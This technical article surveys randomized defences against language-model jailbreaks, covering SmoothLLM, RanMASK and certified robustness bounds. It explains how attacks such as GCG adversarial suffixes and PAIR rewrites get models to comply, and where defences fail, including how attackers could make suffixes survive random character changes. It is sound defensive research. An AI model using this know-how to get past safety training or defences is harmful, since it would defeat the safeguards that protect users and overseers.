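# Randomized defences for language models and lower bounds on their worst-case robustness

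## Jailbreaks, random defences and what worst-case robustness means

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for malware. A jailbreak prompt is an input, written by hand or optimized by a computer, that is meant to make the model comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story or translate it into a rare language, while others look like gibberish.

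One family of defences randomly changes some of the characters or words in a prompt before the model reads it. This is meant to stop finely tuned attacks from working while leaving ordinary questions understandable. Several of these defences do well in tests, but tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. A second line of work therefore tries to prove whether, for a given prompt, any alteration within a set limit can defeat the defence.

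### Tokens, suffixes and AdvBench

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks that a tokenizer draws from a fixed vocabulary V. Vocabularies run to tens of thousands of entries; *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a size of 50,257 in one calculation. Some defences alter characters and others alter tokens, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. Chen and colleagues point out that an extra space between a request and the text after it can produce a quite different sequence of tokens. A number of edits therefore means little unless the unit is given.

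The standard optimized attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request intact and append an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens. A search procedure adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to open its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A reply that starts this way tends to continue with the harmful content. The target includes the restatement because an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "sure" more likely.

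The same paper introduced AdvBench, a benchmark with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. To save computation, later papers often use only 50 of the behaviours, and not necessarily the same 50. Chen and colleagues reuse a random sample from earlier work, while Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use a subset without duplicates or near-duplicates. With 50 prompts, a different outcome on one prompt changes the result by two percentage points.

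### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked prompts for which the attack gets the unwanted output. Zou and colleagues counted a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction as a success and acknowledged that deciding this may take human judgment. An easier method checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if none appears.

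Phrase matching is a bad substitute. *JailbreakBench* (2024) had three experts label 300 prompts and replies, and the phrase-matching judge agreed with them on 56.0%. It errs in both directions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists "As an" as a refusal phrase alongside "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a harmful answer with a sentence beginning "As an example" would count as a refusal. The opposite error, counting failed attacks as successes, can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and measured a success rate of 96.0% by phrase matching. A language model that scored the same attack for refusal, specificity and convincingness put it at 2.7%. On Vicuna-7B, one of their three models, 31 of the 50 final replies merely translated the request back into English. For GCG on the same model, phrase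 matching gave 90% and the language model gave 34%.

There are better judges than the phrase list. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on 400 human-labelled replies. The best, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. Research on random defences still uses phrase lists, however. Chen and colleagues use one in their attack tests and state that it does not evaluate harmfulness. Phrase lists suit this setting poorly because random changes garble prompts, and a model that answers a garbled prompt with a puzzled remark has neither refused nor helped.

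The number of attempts matters as well. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K,

which for p = 0.01 and K = 90 comes to about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the plain AdvBench requests with no attack on them. With one reply per request their stricter judge found no successes, and with 100 replies per request it found at least one for half of the requests. (A rough manual check gave 42%.) A defence that draws new random changes for every query gives a patient attacker the same kind of repeated chance.

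### How much the attacker may change

A proof about "every attack" needs a budget, which is a rule that defines which altered prompts the proof covers. For example, the prompt "tell me how to pick a lock" has seven tokens if, for simplicity, we count each word as one.

An attacker limited to substitutions may replace up to d tokens with any others but may not add or remove any. Changing "lock" to "safe" is one substitution. The substitution distance, written ℓ0, is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Even two substitutions give the attacker many options. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 53 billion ways to change exactly two of the seven tokens.

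A suffix attack such as GCG leaves the request unchanged and appends up to d tokens to it. Twenty free tokens allow about 10^94 different suffixes, too many to try them all. A theorem about substitutions does not directly cover these attacks, because the attacked prompt is longer than the original. Chen and colleagues therefore pad the prompt beforehand and count substitutions within the padding. They warn that the resulting number is not the length of an arbitrary suffix that the defence withstands.

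General edits include insertions and deletions anywhere. Deleting "tell" from the example and adding "please" at the end gives an edit distance of 2. But every remaining word moves one place to the left, so the substitution distance is 7, the largest possible. A guarantee for two substitutions therefore does not cover this almost identical prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes two intermediate budgets, which let an attacker insert at most d tokens either as one block or scattered through the prompt (an "infusion").

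None of these budgets measures changes in meaning. One substitution turns "pick a lock" into "pick a peach", so a harmful-prompt detector certified to flag the first prompt after any single substitution would also have to flag the second.

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows as well as the attacker's budget. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defence, while a black-box attacker has less access. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, the black-box attacker optimizes a suffix against the undefended model and then tries it on the defended one.

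### Averaging over random copies

The random defences share one form. The defender takes the prompt x, draws a randomized text z from a noise distribution p(z|x), and runs a base function f on z instead of x. The base function may be a safety detector, or a chat model together with a judge of its replies, and its score lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the result the defender wants. The defender usually repeats this on several copies and combines the scores. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, for instance, change random characters in each copy and let the majority of the replies decide. The object behind all of these procedures is the average score over every possible randomized text, the smoothed function

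g(x) = E[f(z)] = Σ_z f(z) p(z|x).

Suppose a prompt consists of the two tokens "pick lock" and the defence blanks each token independently with probability 1/4. Both stay visible with probability 9/16, only "pick" with probability 3/16, only "lock" with probability 3/16, and neither with probability 1/16. Let the detector return 1 whenever it receives the token "lock" and 0 otherwise. Then its average output is g = 9/16 + 3/16 = 3/4.

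The defender also fixes a threshold τ, which g must reach for the defence to count as holding. When f returns only 0 or 1, a majority vote amounts to averaging with a threshold of about one half. At τ = 1/2 the smoothed detector flags "pick lock". If an attacker replaced "lock" with a synonym outside the detector's repertoire, g would be 0 and the detector would not flag the prompt. A score well above τ on the original prompt therefore does not by itself mean safety against even one substitution.

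The clean score p_A is the value of g on the prompt before the attacker changes it. Summing over all z is infeasible for a real prompt, so p_A is estimated by sampling. Chen and colleagues draw a million randomized copies of each prompt and use a lower estimate at 99% confidence. The worst-case score p_adv is the lowest value g could take on any prompt within the budget, given only the clean score. If p_adv ≥ τ, the prompt has a certificate that no edit within the budget can push g below the threshold. The certified radius is the largest number of edits for which this holds on that prompt.

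The method comes from image classification. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran a classifier on many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and took the class it returned most often. They proved that no change to the image below a computable size alters this class. They built on weaker guarantees by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs for changes of Euclidean length under 0.5. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it carries over to large, opaque models such as language models, though text needs other kinds of noise.

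### Three things one can certify

The mathematics is the same whatever f is, but what the guarantee is worth depends heavily on it. Chen and colleagues describe three choices.

The base function can be a safety detector, which reads the prompt and returns a score near 1 if the prompt is harmful. A certificate then means that a harmful prompt stays flagged under every edit within the budget. It does not cover false alarms on harmless prompts or harmful requests that the detector misses before any edit. The certificate also depends on the threshold τ, which can be very low. Chen and colleagues set it to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so a prompt is flagged when the detector's average score is about 46 in a million. Detector certificates can also be obtained without random noise. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* describes erase-and-check, a procedure that runs a filter on the prompt and on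 versions of it with tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter finds any of them harmful. If an attacker has added few enough tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so the procedure flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter catches the original.

Alternatively, f can be the probability that the model does *not* begin its reply with "sure". Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − 1/|V|, so that "sure" is no more likely than if the model picked its first token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. This would block attacks that aim for "sure", but not those that aim for "Certainly" or for the first step of the instructions, and Chen and colleagues say that the approach does not apply to such attacks. The reverse problem is that a reply can start with "sure" and be harmless, as in the joke example from GCG.

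The third choice comes closest to what people care about. The model answers the randomized prompt, a judge returns 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not, and g(x) is the probability of a safe answer. A certificate guarantees that this probability stays at τ or above. The guarantee depends on the judge, so if the judge only checks for a list of refusal phrases, the certificate only covers whether those phrases appear. The probability also applies to each query separately. By the formula above, if it is guaranteed to be at least 99%, an attacker with 90 attempts and fresh randomness each time could still have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Chen and colleagues think practical certificates of this kind are difficult to get, and their experiments certify only detectors.

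### Why attacks and proofs bound robustness from opposite sides

A defence is worst-case robust on a prompt if no attack within the budget would succeed, including attacks that nobody would ever find. Robustness over a set of prompts can be measured as the share on which this is true.

A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken on that prompt, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, since another search, or the same one with more steps, might have succeeded. Cohen and colleagues note that, for defences without proofs, one can say only that a specific attack found nothing, and they list several image defences that stronger attacks later broke. The share of prompts that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

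A certificate covers every prompt within the budget, including those no attacker has thought of, so the share of prompts with a certificate is a lower bound (up to the small chance of a sampling error in the clean score). Methods of this kind err on the side of caution. They may decline to certify a prompt that no attack can break, and a missing certificate does not show that a weakness exists. Put in order:

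certified share ≤ worst-case robustness ≤ share surviving white-box attacks ≤ share surviving black-box attacks.

We expect the last inequality to hold because a competent attacker with full access should do at least as well as one with less, but it isn't a theorem. As an invented example, if 15 of 50 prompts have certificates and the best known attack breaks 9, worst-case robustness is between 30% (15/50) and 82% (41/50).

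Suppose a certificate for a random defence guarantees that replies are safe with probability at least τ. A single harmful reply does not refute it, because the guarantee allows harmful replies with probability up to 1 − τ. To refute it, an attacker would have to show that the probability of a safe reply, averaged over the defence's random draws, is below τ.

The upper and lower bounds also bracket the same quantity only if they refer to the same system, attack budget and criterion of success, and in published work they often do not. In their white-box tests, Chen and colleagues attack defended chat models with 20-token suffixes and count refusal phrases. Llama-3-8B with random token replacement still refuses on 82% of the prompts, a figure they regard as a loose upper bound. Their certificates apply to safety detectors and measure the attack budget in substitutions, so the difference between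 the two results would not show how much remains unknown about either system.

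## SmoothLLM, random character changes and a vote

Robey and colleagues published SmoothLLM in October 2023 and last revised their paper in June 2024. They present it as the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks. It works with any chat model, including closed ones, because it needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals. Besides attack tests, the paper contains a formula that they call a certificate. The formula holds only if the attack has a particular weakness, so it does not prove robustness to every edit within a budget.

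### The algorithm

The defender chooses the share q of characters to change, the number of copies N, and a margin γ for the vote, normally 1/2. For a prompt of m characters, SmoothLLM makes N copies and randomly alters each one by M = ⌊qm⌋ characters (q times m, rounded down). New characters come uniformly at random from an alphabet of v = 100 printable characters. There are three ways to alter a copy:

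- *Insert* picks M positions at random and adds a new character after each.
- *Swap* picks M positions at random and replaces the character at each. (Despite the name, no two characters trade places.)
- *Patch* picks a block of M consecutive characters and replaces the whole block.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender does not know whether it contains an adversarial suffix or where the suffix begins. They therefore corrupt the request as well as any suffix.

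The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each reply 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The vote is 1 if the share of jailbroken replies exceeds γ, and 0 otherwise. With ten copies and γ = 1/2, the attacker needs at least six jailbroken replies to win the vote. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen reply that agrees with the vote, rather than a separate refusal message, so the user gets a jailbroken reply if the vote is 1.

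The share of safe replies among the N copies estimates the smoothed function g, whose base function is the model and the judge together. The defence succeeds if this estimate is at least 1/2. With ten copies the estimate is rough, and if g is 0.6 on an attacked prompt, the defence still loses the vote about one time in six.

Robey and colleagues use a different judge for each attack, taken from the work that introduced that attack. The judge for GCG checks for a list of refusal phrases, and any reply without one counts as a jailbreak, even an answer to a cookery question. This does limited damage because the vote only selects which reply to return, so the user still gets an answer, though to a misspelt version of the question. The same judge decides the vote and scores the defended system, so its mistakes are hard to notice in the results.

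### Fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM rests on an observation about GCG. Robey and colleagues took GCG suffixes that jailbroke Vicuna on 98% of the AdvBench prompts and Llama 2 on 51%, and randomly changed between 5% and 20% of the characters in the suffix alone. At nearly every level the success rate fell by at least half. At 10% it dropped below 1% for some kinds of change. (The running text names insertions and patches, the figure caption swaps.)

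Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, attribute this to GCG's search, which finds a precise string that exploits quirks in how the model processes tokens. Changing a few random characters is often enough to break that string. An attack that relies on the meaning of its words should be harder to disrupt.

The tests with the complete defence fit this explanation. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. Robey and colleagues also ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and q = 5% on the prompts of JailbreakBench. It cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. Llama 2 and GPT-4 resisted these GCG prompts almost completely even without a defence. PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose until the target complies, remained much more effective. Its success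 rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5.

There is little reason to use SmoothLLM if GCG is the only concern. In the same comparison, a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, reduced GCG's average success rate to 0.5%, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which had an average success rate of 21% against SmoothLLM and 36% against the filter.

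The study also included RandomSearch, an attack that tunes a prompt by random trial, and AmpleGCG, a model trained to generate suffixes. SmoothLLM reduced the success rates of both to nearly zero. But for the charts with these results, Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and plotted the best combination, and a defender who does not know which attack is coming cannot tune the defence to it in this way.

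The SmoothLLM paper also tests an attacker who knows about the defence. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how the model's output responds to small changes in the input, and SmoothLLM has none because of its random draws and its vote. Averaging the gradients over several altered copies does not work either, since changing characters changes the number of tokens, so the copies' gradients no longer match up token by token. The paper therefore attacks a substitute that randomly changes the tokens of the suffix. The resulting suffixes were no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is limited evidence, because the suffixes were optimised against token changes but tested against character changes, and because an attacker can do without gradients, as PAIR does.

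### What it costs

SmoothLLM sends N prompts to the model for every prompt it receives. N was rarely above 20 in the experiments, and small values already helped. With two copies and q = 10%, swaps cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. Two copies work this well partly because a tie counts as a failed attack, so the attacker has to succeed on both.

Robey and colleagues compare this with the computation needed to produce a single GCG suffix, which is about 256,000 queries and one and a half to two hours of computing. The comparison makes the defence look a little more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the defender must run N queries for every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless.

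The loss of ordinary accuracy is more serious. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, it scored 70.3% under patches and 64.3% under swaps. With only two copies under swaps, it scored 55.1%, not far above guessing. Robey and colleagues add that the defended and undefended scores are particularly close on two other benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, but the undefended scores on both were already not far above guessing. On OpenBookQA, which has four answer options, Llama 2 fell from 33.8% to between 22.8% and 24.8% at q = 5% with swaps, about what guessing would give. On ToxiGen, a yes-or-no task, the undefended models scored only 52% to 53%. Patches reduced accuracy the least, but at two copies they also let through the most attacks, 39.8% on Vicuna.

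They suggest a variant that avoids most of this loss. It raises the margin to (N − 1)/N, so the vote is 1 only if all N replies are jailbreaks, and when the vote is 0 it returns the model's reply to the unaltered prompt. Followed literally, this rule would let attacks through, because if the random changes break a GCG suffix, the vote is 0 and the user receives the reply to the intact attack. The success rates they report for GCG against the variant, 0% to 2%, suggest that the experiments used a different rule from the printed one. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a safer rule in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their defence answers the original question only if most of the altered copies were accepted, and otherwise returns one of the refusals.

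### Later tests

Researchers have since re-tested SmoothLLM many times, mostly as a baseline for a defence of their own. These tests may understate its performance, because few people tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Lin and colleagues give the most detailed comparison. They used AdvBench for the attacks and a set of 541 instructions to measure how often the model still does what it is told. AutoDAN-Turbo, the newest of their attacks, combines jailbreak strategies and refines them over repeated attempts. Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with SmoothLLM.

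| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 80% → 52% | 38.1% → 19.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 31% → 24% | 36.6% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 60% → 53% | 61.6% → 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 34% | 64% → 56% | 63.2% → 44.0% |

The old result for GCG on Llama 2 still holds. On Qwen2.5, the newest of the four models, SmoothLLM removed less than half of GCG's successes, and it made little difference to AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on any model except Vicuna. It also cut instruction accuracy by about half on the three open models. Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR, which needs no gradients, directly against the defended systems. Its success rates rose a little, to 60% on Vicuna, 8% on Llama 2, 28% on Qwen2.5 and 40% on GPT-3.5.

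Other comparisons gave similar results. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2025 study of jailbreak guardrails, SmoothLLM had the highest attack success rate of its group, 0.303. *SoK* suggests this is because random changes mainly help against GCG-type suffixes. In *EvoDefense* (2026), jailbreaks made elsewhere and transferred to models with SmoothLLM succeeded between 0% and 94.2% of the time, depending on the model and the attack.

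In the tests in *SecurityLingua* (2025), RandomSearch often got past SmoothLLM, which contradicts the near-zero success rate that Robey and colleagues originally found. Robey and colleagues chose the best N and q, which may explain part of the difference. Estimates of false refusals also differ. SmoothLLM refused about 4% of ordinary queries in *SecurityLingua*, and its false-positive rate was among the higher ones in the guardrail study, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, call the over-refusal caused by such defences negligible.

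Zhang and colleagues also sent unsafe questions without jailbreaks to six open models. SmoothLLM hardly changed how often the models answered. The rate fell from 28.0% to 27.5% on Mistral and from 7.5% to 7.0% on Llama 3.1, and the largest improvement was four percentage points, on Qwen2. A small effect was expected, since random changes can disrupt a jailbreak but these questions had none. They also found that SmoothLLM was among the defences that needed the most computation, because it processes each request repeatedly.

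According to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks in AI agents (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the important result in such tests is how much a defence adds to the safety training the model already has. In the table, PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 is only 6% with the defence, but it was already as low as 12% without any. Mia and colleagues also point out a drawback for agents, which call a model repeatedly to plan, use tools and check results. Defences that repeat each call may have to do so at every step.

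SmoothLLM is still a fairly good defence against gibberish suffixes on the models it was designed for, but a weak one against attacks in readable language. The models in the detailed re-tests are small or old, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems of 2026.

### The k-unstable guarantee

To derive a formula for the probability that the defence succeeds, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack fails once enough characters of its suffix change. The attacked prompt is a request G followed by a suffix S that jailbreaks the model. They call S *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of S are replaced with different characters. If k = 2, the attack still works after one character is changed but always fails after two or more are.

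The rest is counting. Consider the swap version, with a suffix of m_S characters in a prompt of m characters. Each copy gets M swaps at random positions, and X of these fall inside the suffix. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. There are C(m, M) equally likely sets of positions, and those with exactly i positions in the suffix number C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i). So

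Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

One copy defeats the attack if X is at least k. Call the probability of this s:

s = Pr[X = k] + Pr[X = k + 1] + … ,

where the sum runs up to M or m_S, whichever is smaller. Since the copies are independent, the number that defeat the attack follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The defence wins if at least half of them do, so the defence success probability is

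DSP = Σ C(N, t) · s^t · (1 − s)^(N − t), summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Take a prompt of 100 characters with a suffix of 20, and let the defence make 10 swaps per copy. The probability that all ten miss the suffix is C(80, 10)/C(100, 10), or 0.095. The probability that exactly one hits it is 20 · C(80, 9)/C(100, 10), or 0.268. If k = 2, both outcomes leave the attack working, so

s = 1 − 0.095 − 0.268 = 0.637.

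A vote of ten copies then succeeds with probability 0.889, counting ties as successes. If the defence needed six of the ten copies, the probability would be 0.72.

This calculation ignores the fact that a swap draws its new character from the whole alphabet, so one time in a hundred it draws the character that was already there. Robey and colleagues include this in their formula, and it lowers s only to 0.631. However, their printed formula mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), which would make s about 0.10 in this example. This must be an error, because the probabilities for all possible values of X would add up to 0.33 instead of 1. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct version.

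Everything depends on k, as the same example shows for other values:

| k | One copy defeats the attack | Vote of 10 copies succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.002 |

When s is above one half, adding copies pushes the defence's success probability towards 1, and when s is clearly below one half, towards 0. If a suffix survives two changed characters instead of one, a defence that usually worked will usually fail. The effect is similar for the prompts in the original experiments, which for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM swaps eight characters, and s is 0.99 if k is 2 but only 0.01 if k is 8. Robey and colleagues plot both values of k and note that a larger k requires a larger q. The accuracy results show that raising q makes the model less accurate.

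Lin and colleagues offer a simpler condition that covers any defence of this form. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean, the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

s ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, their bound requires a single copy to defeat the attack with probability 0.887. They describe the bound as tight, but by the binomial formula about 0.70 is enough. More importantly, s is an input to their theorem. To reason about s, they assume that the chance of a refusal grows at least in proportion to q, which again assumes that the attack is fragile.

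### Why this is not a worst-case bound

The formula of Robey and colleagues covers one suffix at a time, and only if its k is known, whereas a worst-case bound would cover every suffix up to a given length. The defender chooses q and N, but k depends on the suffix, which the attacker chooses. If k is larger than the number of changed characters, the formula gives a success probability of zero.

It might still be useful if one could show that no suffix has a large k, but nobody has. The measurements cover only suffixes found by GCG, which searches for strings that work exactly as written and does not favor those that also work with typos. The suffixes' fragility may therefore come from the search and not be true of suffixes in general. An attacker could prefer candidates that survive random changes, for instance by scoring each one on several altered copies. The substitute attack described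 above tried something like this and failed, but it was only one such search.

There is also direct evidence that some attacks are not fragile. PAIR prompts are ordinary sentences, and a reader can usually understand one with 5% of its letters wrong. In the original tests on Vicuna, nearly half of the PAIR prompts got past SmoothLLM. These prompts don't contradict the theorem, because they are not suffixes attached to an unchanged request, but an attacker could write a suffix in plain English too.

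Taken literally, the assumption is almost certainly false even for GCG. It requires that *every* string that differs from S in at least k places fails. Suppose GCG, started from two different points, finds two working suffixes of the same length for the same request that differ in k or more places. Then neither is k-unstable, because each is a counterexample for the other. A random change would almost never turn one into the other, so this doesn't matter in practice, but the definition is much stronger than the defence requires.

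The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that altering the request makes no difference. The definition compares suffixes attached to the intact request, but SmoothLLM alters the request too. In most cases this probably helps the defence, since the model may not understand what it is supposed to do. It could also weaken the defence if a misspelt harmful word is less likely to trigger a refusal.

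The formula is still useful because it shows why a vote helps and how q and N interact. Robey and colleagues introduce it as a simplified setting for choosing these parameters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates it with the same assumption. Lower bounds that assume nothing about the suffix also exist for random character changes. They come from comparing how probable each altered text is with and without the attack, rather than from counting how many changes land in the suffix.

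### The (k, ε)-unstable revision

Kumarappan and Mehrotra set out to replace the all-or-nothing assumption with one that fits the data. They generated GCG and PAIR prompts for 500 harmful requests, changed a growing number of characters, and measured how often the attack still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. If the prompts were k-unstable, the success rate would drop to zero at some point. It declined gradually instead, and a curve of the form

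ASR(k) = a · e^(−bk) + c

fitted well in every combination they tried, with R² above 0.9. The constant b gives the speed of the decline, and c is the success rate that remains however many characters change. They motivate the shape by supposing that a suffix has a few critical characters and that each change has the same independent chance of hitting one. PAIR generally had a slower decline and a higher floor than GCG.

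Their weaker assumption allows for exceptions. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if a randomly altered copy with at least k changed characters in the suffix still jailbreaks the model with probability at most ε. The probability is taken over the random changes that SmoothLLM makes to both the request and the suffix. This fixes both technical faults in the older definition. Another working suffix no longer matters if random changes almost never produce it, and the probability now includes the effect of damage to the request.

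The formula needs only one new factor. With probability Pr[X ≥ k] a copy receives enough changes, and then it defeats the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. Therefore

s ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

The vote works as before. With ε = 0, the bound reduces to the earlier result. With ε = 0.05, the example with 100 characters and k = 2 gives s ≥ 0.605, and the vote succeeds with probability at least 0.84. The bound assumes that the attack succeeds on every copy with fewer than k changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a more favourable version that uses the fitted curve for those copies, which makes part of the bound an estimate.

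They illustrate the method with an organization that wants SmoothLLM to stop GCG on Llama 2 with probability 95%. For swaps, the fitted curve is 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls to 5% at k = 5.49, so they take k = 6 and ε = 0.05. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 24 swaps, they conclude that ten copies are typically enough. But by their formula s is at least 0.929, so two copies would be enough.

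The choice of random change makes a great difference. For patches on the same model, the curve is 0.165 · e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427, which falls to 5% only at k = 28. A patch in this example covers 24 characters, so no guarantee with ε = 0.05 is available. A tolerance of 4% would be impossible at any k, because the curve never falls below 4.27%.

A subtler difficulty is that the definition concerns a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. The average can be 5% because every suffix survives 5% of the time, or because one suffix in twenty always survives and the others never do. In the first case, a vote over the ten copies in the organization's example stops the attack with probability above 99.99%. In the second, the defence fails against that one suffix in twenty no matter how many copies it makes, so its overall success rate cannot exceed 95%. An attacker who finds such a suffix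 would keep using it. Telling the two cases apart requires altering each suffix many times and looking at the distribution of survival rates.

The revision does not remove the main objection either. The fitted constants describe the prompts that two existing attacks produced, and an attacker can change them by writing prompts that better withstand character changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adjust the suffix in response to the altered copies. They also state that the constants must be refitted for each model and attack, and that their curves may not carry over to combinations they did not test. Their result is a forecast of how SmoothLLM will do against attacks like those in the sample. It is better grounded than the original formula because ε comes from measurements, but a worst-case guarantee would require proving a limit on ε for every suffix the attacker could write,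 which cannot be done from a sample of suffixes.

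## Masking or replacing tokens, then repairing the text

SmoothLLM has the model answer misspelt text without repairing it first. Other randomized defences change whole words or tokens, and the more recent ones repair the text before the model answers.

Take the request "tell me how to pick a lock", followed by the made-up suffix "}} oak describing == tuple", and count each item between spaces as one token. Masking noise blanks every token independently with probability β. With β = 1/4 it blanks three of the twelve tokens on average, for instance:

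tell me ___ to pick a lock }} oak ___ == ___

Replacement noise chooses positions in the same way but puts a random other token from the vocabulary in each:

tell me copper to pick a lock }} oak Tuesday == ferry

Most readers can restore "how" in either version, although in the one with replaced tokens they must first notice that "copper" does not belong. Nobody could restore the optimized suffix, because nothing in it makes "describing" or "tuple" more likely than any other token. A 20-token suffix survives intact with probability 0.75^20, about 0.3%. The noise can also damage the request. "Pick" and "lock" both survive with probability 0.56, and if the noise blanks "lock", the missing word could just as well be "card".

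### RanMASK

Masking was first used to defend text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. Attacks on these classifiers swap words for synonyms or misspell them ("fo0tba1l") until the category changes. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed RanMASK, which does not require knowing the attacker's list of synonyms. It makes many copies of the text, blanks a fixed share of the words at random positions in each, classifies each copy and returns the most common category. Most copies are missing some of the altered words, and those left are often too few to mislead the classifier.

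Because the classifier has to handle texts with many masked words, Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model that learned by guessing masked words, and trained it further on masked examples of the task. They tested it on AG News (news items on four topics) and SST2 (sentences from film reviews, positive or negative). "Certified words" in the table is the published number of words that an attacker can change without changing the result, for at least half of the texts.

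| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News certified words | SST2 accuracy | SST2 certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Almost any four words from a news item about football are enough to identify its topic, but a review's sentiment may depend on a single word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose only positive word is "love". If more than half of the words are masked, most masked copies lack it. *CERT-ED* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of IMDB film reviews fell to 50% when it masked 95% of the words.

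The certified numbers of altered words seem to be one too high. The proof counts only copies in which every altered word is masked, and the right category has to win more than half of all copies. At 40% masking, a single altered word remains visible in 60% of the copies, so a certificate for even one word is impossible, yet the table lists a certificate for one word. This is probably because the printed procedure raises the number of words until the test fails, then returns the number that failed instead of the last one that passed. One term in the formula also averages over random positions, although a real attacker would choose the positions.

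RanMASK improved accuracy under attack a lot on AG News and much less on SST2. TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms, reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 15.8% on AG News and 5.4% on SST2. With RanMASK, accuracy was 55.1% on AG News (at 90% masking) and 12.9% on SST2 (at 30%). At 30% masking, about half of the copies of an average SST2 sentence still contain every altered word. Zeng and colleagues got 23.4% by masking improbable words more often, but their proof covers only masks placed uniformly at random. Some of the gain on AG News comes from the vote, which gives the attacker's search less information. When they averaged the classifier's scores instead, accuracy under attack was 42.7%.

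### Letting the model fill in the gaps

RanMASK requires training on masked text, which is impossible if the defender can only send queries to the model. Without this training, language models perform poorly on masked text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) points out that this can make the certified radius small, since the radius depends on how well the model does on the noisy copies.

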